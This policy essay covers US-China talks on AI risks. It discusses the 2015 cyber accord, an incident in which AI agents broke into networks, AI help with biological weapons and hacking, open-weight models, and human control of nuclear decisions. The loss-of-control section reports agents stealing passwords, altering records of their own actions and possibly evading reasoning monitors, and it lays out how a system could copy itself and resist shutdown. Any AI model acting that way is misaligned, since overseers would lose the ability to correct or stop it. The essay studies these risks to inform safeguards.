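Chinese hacking of companies did fall. In *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) counted the networks broken into each month by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The figure fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline was under way by mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye linked it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American measures such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Other observers credit the sanctions that Washington was preparing just before the 2015 summit. Some of the fall may also reflect better concealment, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected and thought the remaining attacks were more focused.

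The improvement did not last. A senior official at the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China was breaking the accord, and a month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets for China's Ministry of State Security. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. China has denied such accusations.

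The accord probably helped to confirm a change that other pressures had begun. It asked each government to give up something it could choose not to do. Governments don't choose to have AI accidents, so a promise not to have one is worth little, and sanctions cannot deter a government from something it doesn't know about. Sanctions might persuade a government to supervise its companies more closely, and it could also promise to do so.

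### Lasting loss of control

OpenAI could stop the July agents because they depended on its computers. Some researchers fear a system that nobody could stop. They argue that training encourages persistence because developers reward models for completing difficult tasks. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that more resources and not being switched off make almost any goal easier to achieve, so a capable system may seek resources and try to stay on, whatever its task. A capable enough system could copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach and hide its activity. If it also surpassed people at hacking and research, they might never regain control.

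The July attack supports the early steps of this argument. Agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, and some abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and gain access for the group. They also tried to alter records of what they had done. The Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and said it might be the last one.

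There is much less evidence for the later steps. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their cooperation was disorganised, and some got in one another's way. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its normal customer settings can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. These are the company's own figures, and it had improved its monitors with the attack in mind. The monitoring could also fail if a future system did not write down its plans.

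Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary safeguards applies here too. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute raised a different doubt, comparing research on AI scheming with 1970s studies of ape language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. Observers could easily make the same mistake with the July agents, which sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". But the agents did steal passwords and copy data, whatever they meant by those words.

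No AI system is known to have permanently escaped its developers' control. The incidents of 2026 showed that the usual barriers can fail for weeks before anyone notices, which is enough reason to discuss the risk, even though they do not show how likely a permanent escape is.

An AI accident in one country would also concern its rival. For example, a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory and needed computing power would have reason to spread to American data centres, which have more advanced chips than Chinese ones. American engineers would then have to contain a system that only its Chinese developers understood, while their government wondered whether China had sent it. Most of the publicly known accidents so far have been American, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

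The two sides share fewer interests when an accident is small. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and a pause like that gives competitors time. Some officials might therefore be glad to see a rival's leading company in trouble, and the company's own government might hesitate to report a failure that made its industry look weak. Talks are likely to go better if they begin with accidents that could damage the other country's power grid or hospitals.

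### What a delegation could ask for

The most useful request is for early notice, even when the facts are incomplete. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Each government could require its companies to report an intrusion abroad within a fixed period after discovering it, and could name an office to receive foreign notices so that warnings don't end up in a public inbox. The incident channel would carry these notices between the two governments.

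States should not have to know what kind of AI incident has occurred before giving notice of it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction is sensible, but a victim can rarely tell on the first day which kind it is. A delegation could ask for the same initial message in both cases, covering when the activity began, which systems it reached and whether it has stopped.

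Each side could also promise to halt an agent while investigating a complaint about it. This would extend the 2015 norm on requests for help to activity that nobody intended. A rival might abuse the promise by complaining about every important training run, so the promise should cover only agents that are reaching critical infrastructure abroad, and each halt should last only a few hours or days.

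After an incident, the victim will want evidence. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, but no government would allow a rival's experts to do that. A delegation could instead ask for a report by investigators who do not work for the company, and for the times and network addresses of the agents' activity, which the victim can check against its own records.

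Shared precautions for hacking tests would prevent some accidents. Testers could name invented targets using internet domains reserved for testing, which cannot belong to a real website. They could also check that a test is offline and monitor it throughout. Neither side would have to reveal its test questions or how capable its models are.

A delegation should not ask for every technical detail of how an agent got in, because the same flaw may remain unrepaired in thousands of other systems. It should also offer something in return, such as an agreement that giving notice does not admit legal responsibility. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet until it knows everything. In the Medicare case, four weeks passed between OpenAI's own record of the breach and its email to Australia.

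## Weapons knowledge for non-state groups, compared with biological weapons

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended, but terrorists and criminals can also use AI to cause harm on purpose. Until recently, a small group that wanted to kill thousands of people or disable a country's computers usually lacked the skilled staff to do it. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and some trained scientists, but the anthrax it released in 1993 hurt no one. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than a state with a chemical arsenal could have killed. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who had the skills that Aum's members lacked, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

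AI could supply some of the skill these groups lack. In biology it can act as a tutor, but a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. In hacking, an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself, so hackers are likely to benefit sooner.

Neither the United States nor China gains if non-state groups become more dangerous. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) repeats a warning from two academics that a cyberattack on Chinese factories could disrupt the world as the Covid-19 pandemic did. It also mentions a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state groups. That report grew out of unofficial talks with Tsinghua University. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage each other's AI projects, but think these states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from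 terrorists.

Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states" as well as terrorists among the "rogue actors" they want to stop. This definition narrows the interest that the United States and China share, because China is a treaty ally of North Korea, which the United States regards as a pariah. A delegation that wants agreement should therefore discuss only non-state groups.

### Evidence from biology

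The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of summer 2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

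Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Because so few people had finished, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

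The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists within two months. It provides little evidence about today's models, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Real attackers would face a harder task in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. But they might also have more time, some training in biology or better tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, warned in July that combining AI agents with specialist biological software may create abilities that testers miss when they examine each alone (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*).

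For newer models, the main evidence is what their developers publish. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised that threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Even if a company writes, applies and revises its own threshold honestly, a foreign government has no way to check this.

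OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, covers a life-science model. It lists tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and the safeguards it describes include "trust-based access". Such tests measure what a model knows, and Hong and colleagues caution that the scores may overstate how much a beginner can do with the model.

Anthropic's September report on misuse suggests that the concern has moved from beginners to people with training. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

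Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) summarises the same report's five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. One involved a military research institute and another a state-associated laboratory, so the cases are better evidence about state-backed science than about terrorists. Much of the work could equally have served medicine. In a third case, Anthropic estimated that its model had given only limited help.

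### Evidence from hacking

The evidence on hacking is stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist, several criminals and a state spy who each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, criminals took about 34 hours to steal login credentials for more than 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

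Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Most of the criminals wanted money, and none shut down a power grid. But Anthropic found that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who carried it out. A government that assumes only a state could have broken into its networks may now blame a rival state for a criminal's attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests what models can do before criminals obtain them. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. Models are quickly getting better at hacking, but this result does not show what a criminal could do with a filtered public version or against active defenders.

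AI has also replaced skilled staff in a weapons workshop. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used several copies of Anthropic's model Claude as software engineers for a guided rocket. The company's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Even with software written by AI, the group still needed to build working hardware.

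### What earlier controls relied on

Each earlier attempt to keep dangerous science under control took advantage of some practical obstacle. AI weakens some of these obstacles more than others.

| Control | Obstacle it relied on | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Bomb-grade material is scarce and hard to make | Little so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making an effective weapon takes many specialists | May weaken it by giving small groups expert advice |
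| Moratorium on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few scientists could do the work, and most depended on public money | Largely removes it |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Materials and equipment pass through suppliers and customs | Leaves it in place for goods, but not for AI models |

A chatbot cannot produce enriched uranium, so the main barrier to a terrorist nuclear bomb remains. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. This bargain would be hard to copy for AI because it offers access to technology in exchange for restraint, while the United States is restricting China's access to AI chips.

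The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the governments that negotiated it doubted that germs made useful weapons. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, later employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

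The convention therefore failed to stop a determined state. Few terrorists had the expertise to make biological weapons, so it did not have to stop many of them. If AI can do part of the work of a large scientific staff, governments will have to rely more on controlling materials.

**The moratorium on recombinant DNA** began in 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

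AI developers could copy Asilomar's graded precautions, but most developers are companies competing for private money, and no single funder can impose conditions on them all. The moratorium also had to restrain only careful scientists, since hardly anyone else could do the experiments, whereas anyone can use a published AI model.

Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for this risk because it addresses non-state groups. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear equipment to several states. It requires every state to outlaw help for non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports. States report on their own laws to a committee that has no inspectors. The United States and China both voted for the resolution,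 so a delegation could propose applying it to AI without asking either side to accept a new principle. Customs officers can still stop shipments of equipment, but not model downloads.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, add a filter or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of these things to a copy on someone else's computer. If the company finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

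In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on other models installed locally and kept working. Similarly, in one of the biological cases, an intermediary service took requests that Claude had refused and sent them to models with looser safeguards.

A ban in one country would not solve this. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), by the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, points out that China blocks the Hugging Face platform, yet 41% of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so governments have little time to prepare for each new capability.

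Openness also has an advantage, because researchers anywhere can download a model and test it without having to trust its developer. Loke and Casper therefore think open models are a good place for two governments that distrust each other to begin cooperating.

### How American and Chinese interests diverge

The American and Chinese governments both like open models, for different reasons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation. For China, they help modernise industry faster and weaken American chip controls, since a company that cannot buy the best chips can still win users around the world by giving its models away. American officials worry about losing control of this market. A strict limit on open models would hurt China more, because the leading American companies sell access to closed ones.

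The dispute over chips makes this harder to settle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. A US rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

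Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips so that terrorists cannot get them. The aim is reasonable, but Beijing has good reason to think that an American chip-tracking system would mainly track Chinese companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap when the United States proposes limiting a capability. The newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva soon turned the discussion to export controls.

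### What the two sides could agree on

The two governments could agree on which dangers to test for before a model's release, and on what result should delay the publication of its weights. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group. Each side could then test the other's published models in its own laboratories, without sharing its questions. The tests should measure what an open model can do with its safeguards removed, because an attacker would remove them. A test that counts only refusals would not measure this. It would also look one-sided to Beijing, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did in an evaluation that MacCarthy and Schonander cite.

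Neither country's rules clearly require such tests. President Trump's June order set up voluntary evaluations. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and its newer framework on dangerous capabilities is only guidance, the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A company that publishes a model for others to download may fall outside the binding rules. Trump also told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between two governments therefore has a better chance than a global treaty.

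Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a known pathogen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have done this voluntarily since 2009, and they include GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing. The US and Chinese governments could each make screening compulsory for their own suppliers. This would help regardless of which AI model an attacker had used, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its AI. Chinese and American scientists already worked together on biosecurity in 2021, when Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write a code of conduct for biologists.

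Screening cannot stop someone who already has a pathogen, and suppliers would have to keep updating their lists. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. RAND recommends several layers of defence for this reason.

If a company in one country caught a terrorist group using its model, its government could give the other country's government the group's name and general aim without describing the weapon. The two governments would first have to agree on whom the arrangement covers, because Beijing might use the word "terrorist" for a dissident whom Washington wants to protect.

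The greatest obstacle is that each side may suspect the other of making biological weapons itself. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official, said that China still develops them and that the United States must therefore keep its most capable models from Chinese researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). China says it complies with the 1972 convention, but the convention has no inspections that could settle the matter. Nathan Paxton warns in *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Washington security organisation NTI, that if the United States shuts China out of powerful AI, Beijing may start to suspect American intentions in biology as well.

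DNA screening is the easiest measure to agree on despite this suspicion, because each government can apply it at home and benefits even if the other cheats. A delegation should negotiate it separately from chips, so that a dispute about data centres in Malaysia does not delay a safeguard against a pandemic.

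## Human control of nuclear and other military decisions

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by the US Treasury Secretary's account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that people should also take part in other major military decisions. Neither agreement covers what a person needs to decide well. If a software error produces a false warning of incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation, the error has caused a war even though a person made the decision, as both sides promised.

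### From sensors to an order

AI could be used at any stage of the process that leads to the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars pick up signals, and officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals show an attack. Staff prepare options, a leader chooses one, and a communications network carries the order to missile, bomber and submarine crews. Under attack, all this may have to happen within minutes.

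| Stage | What AI could do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out launches in satellite data | Mistake something harmless for a missile |
| Warning | Combine signals and estimate the chance of an attack | Report high confidence in a situation it never met in training |
| Advice | Summarise intelligence and draft options | Leave out doubts, or give different advice each time |
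| Decision | Rank the options | Lead a hurried leader to accept the first one |
| Order | Pass on or carry out the order | Act on a false order, or act too fast for anyone to cancel it |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks AI will almost certainly enter the intelligence systems, conventional weapons and networks around those command systems. A president could then rely on AI without knowing it, for example if an analyst had used a chatbot to summarise reports.

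False information can also come from outside. Nazir and Imtiaz report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. American land-based missiles needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to report either an attack or a false alarm. Within about five minutes, he decided it was a false alarm. By his own account, another 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

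Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and radar operators told him they saw nothing. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and before the half hour was up their radars could have shown no missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore go too far when they say Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain. But Petrov did spare his superiors from having to make that decision in very little time.

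No AI was involved in the 1983 false alarm, and better software might have recognised that the satellite was detecting sunlight. But a modern system could fail in other ways. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks because they have so little data on real ones. An officer would also find it harder to dispute a warning from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct than one from a satellite whose faults he knows.

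People tend to trust a machine too much when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments in which people who monitored a system without a computer aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq war, operators of American Patriot missiles trusted a faulty identification system and fired on friendly aircraft.

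Even a good warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. If a system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, then over 10,000 years it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent system also detected every attack and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, an alarm from both would have a 50% chance of being real. Petrov's radar operators provided this kind of check. Feeding both sets of signals into a single AI model could remove the check, because one error in the model could corrupt both readings.

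If China and the United States both succeed in using AI to speed up military decisions, each will have less time to check whether the other has really attacked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to people.

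### Why secure states can afford to wait

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take such risks depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that expects its submarines to survive can wait out a doubtful alarm, because it can still retaliate if the alarm proves real. It has more reason to automate warning and response if it fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack.

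The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Russia has since worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, while the US Air Force chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation most tempting.

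This theory rests on a few illustrations, and Horowitz says the evidence to test it does not yet exist. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, so the number of weapons cannot explain the decision. The fear that a strike on Moscow would leave nobody to order retaliation explains it better. If the theory is right, a delegation that wants a firm Chinese promise on human control should expect questions about American missile defence and submarine tracking, because both give a rival a reason to loosen that control.

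### Language models in simulated crises

No state is known to have let a language model advise on a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested models in simulated ones. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another team that year compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. That comparison is valuable because the two main studies of 2026 had no human players.

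In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

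| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program escalated a choice that was already extreme. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. Payne found that the models sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything, so Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the result when they write that the models never chose de-escalation.

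Nuclear threats seldom worked in these games, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models planned to exploit the fear that their own accident had caused. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on a rival to recognise an accident, but 21 games are too few to give precise rates. The models were also playing a game that one side had to win. The deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

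*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found contrary evidence on nuclear use. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country each model advised and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

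The difference in what the studies counted helps reconcile their results. Payne counted every game with at least one nuclear strike, however long the game. Jensen and colleagues counted answers to single questions, in which a crisis could not build up over many turns. Their format also limits what can be inferred from the answers, since a model could choose only from five options and could not ask for more information or consult an ally.

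For a military, the more useful finding from Jensen and colleagues is that the models' advice was unstable. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the crisis questions, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

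Neither study can predict how a government would behave. Companies have since replaced many of these models, armed forces would configure their own versions, and a president has advisers who can object. The studies do show that anyone who approves a machine's recommendation needs to know how easily it could have been different.

### How AI could steady a crisis

AI might also prevent false alarms. A system that recognised sunlight on clouds might spare a future officer the false alarm that Petrov faced, and one that detected a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Tired and frightened people make mistakes that a machine would not. Horowitz adds that armed forces have strong reasons to test such systems and keep control of them. He also warns that, after an early failure, officers might ignore a system that has since become reliable, even when it correctly identifies a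 false alarm.

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reviews other possible uses of AI, such as training leaders for crises or exploring what a rival might regard as a red line. She concludes that AI is more likely to destabilise than to stabilise, because its benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. This is true of tools that two rivals would share, but a state can improve its own warning system without its rival's trust, and the rival also benefits from fewer false alarms.

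Zatsepina's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a system can work exactly as designed and still misread an opponent who thinks differently about deterrence. Russian doctrine, for example, treats military and non-military pressure as one continuous effort in peace and war. If Russia sent a signal meant to make an enemy stop, software built on Western assumptions might read it as preparation to attack, a mistake that more accurate sensors would not correct.

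Faster detection gives commanders more time, which they could use either to check the warning or to fire sooner, and whether it helps depends on which they do. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a rule called "default-to-delay", under which a warning system that receives unusual data automatically slows the process down. The rule suits a state that can survive a first strike, but a state that doubts it could survive one would see the delay itself as a danger.

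### Three commitments, word by word

| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The systems around that decision as well | Major operations of any kind, undefined |
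| Main gap | Warning and advice | Non-nuclear operations | Smaller operations, warning and advice |
| Status | White House account of the meeting, not binding | Recommendation to all states, not binding | Bessent's spoken account |

The 2024 statement has the strongest wording but the narrowest scope. It refers to human "control," which means more than participation, but it covers only the final step in the decision process, so a fully automated warning system would not violate it.

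Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the 2026 understanding in two ways on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported. In one version, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). In the other, the promise applies to a "major military operation". The first version would cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, while the second lets each government decide what counts as major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision without having the power to change it.

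VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's phrase, keeping AI systems "under human control", need not refer to weapons. Bessent may have accurately described what the two men said, but an American official who relies on the promise in a crisis would have no agreed Chinese text to cite. The first task for the next round is therefore to agree on one sentence in both languages.

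The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest of the three texts on nuclear weapons and refers to command systems that "integrate artificial intelligence technology". The Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state voted against it or abstained, so the resolution has most support among states that have no such systems.

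The United States voted against the resolution, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Russia also opposed it. Both countries opposed a separate resolution that mainly arranged informal discussions of military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations. The American delegation objected to it as a step towards a "global governance regime". These votes do not show that either country wants machines to launch missiles. Jensen and colleagues count Russia among the seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have promised human control "in some form". However, Russia is not a party to either US-China understanding, and neither understanding limits projects such as Poseidon.

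The United States had accepted wider language before its 2024 statement with China. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers warning and advice, which the 2024 statement leaves out. An American delegation could propose adding the word to the text with China without going beyond what its government has already said.

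### What human control has to specify

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". States would have to answer four questions to make a workable promise of human control.

- **Which decisions?** Raising the alert level, delegating authority to fire and attacking forces that may carry nuclear weapons can all lead to nuclear war before anyone decides on a launch.
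- **Which person?** Wellerstein (2020) observes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, one head of state holds the authority to order nuclear use. For other strikes, it could be anyone from a general to a drone operator.
- **How much time?** A person who has ten seconds can only agree or refuse.
- **What information?** The person needs evidence that the machine has not already filtered, and needs to know what part AI played in the advice.

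In a hypothetical case, two rival states are fighting a limited war at sea. One state's AI system detects six trucks near the other's coast, estimates a 94% chance that they are about to fire at the first state's ships, and recommends a missile strike within four minutes. The trucks may carry nuclear missiles, because the rival uses the same vehicles for nuclear and conventional missiles. A captain looks at the estimate for 15 seconds and approves the strike.

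Bessent's wording, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", is vague. The strike complies with it because the captain was involved, and his government can also say that an attack on six trucks is not major.

A precise wording might read: "Before striking the other side's territory on the advice of an AI system, a commander of at least three-star rank must spend ten minutes reviewing the original sensor data and a second assessment made without that system." The same strike would break this promise, because the captain is too junior, the time is too short and a score is not sensor data. A general who reviewed the original images might notice that the trucks are parked at a nuclear missile base, or might approve the strike anyway.

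Under the precise rule, the trucks may fire and sink a ship while the general reads. A rival that knows about the ten minutes may learn to fire and move away in eight. Armed forces will therefore resist such a rule for ordinary targets. The two sides could limit it to forces that may carry nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. They could keep the exact times in national orders and tell each other which decisions need senior approval. Liao says that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Working through cases like this one together would produce some, without either side revealing how its real systems work.

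### Whether anyone could check

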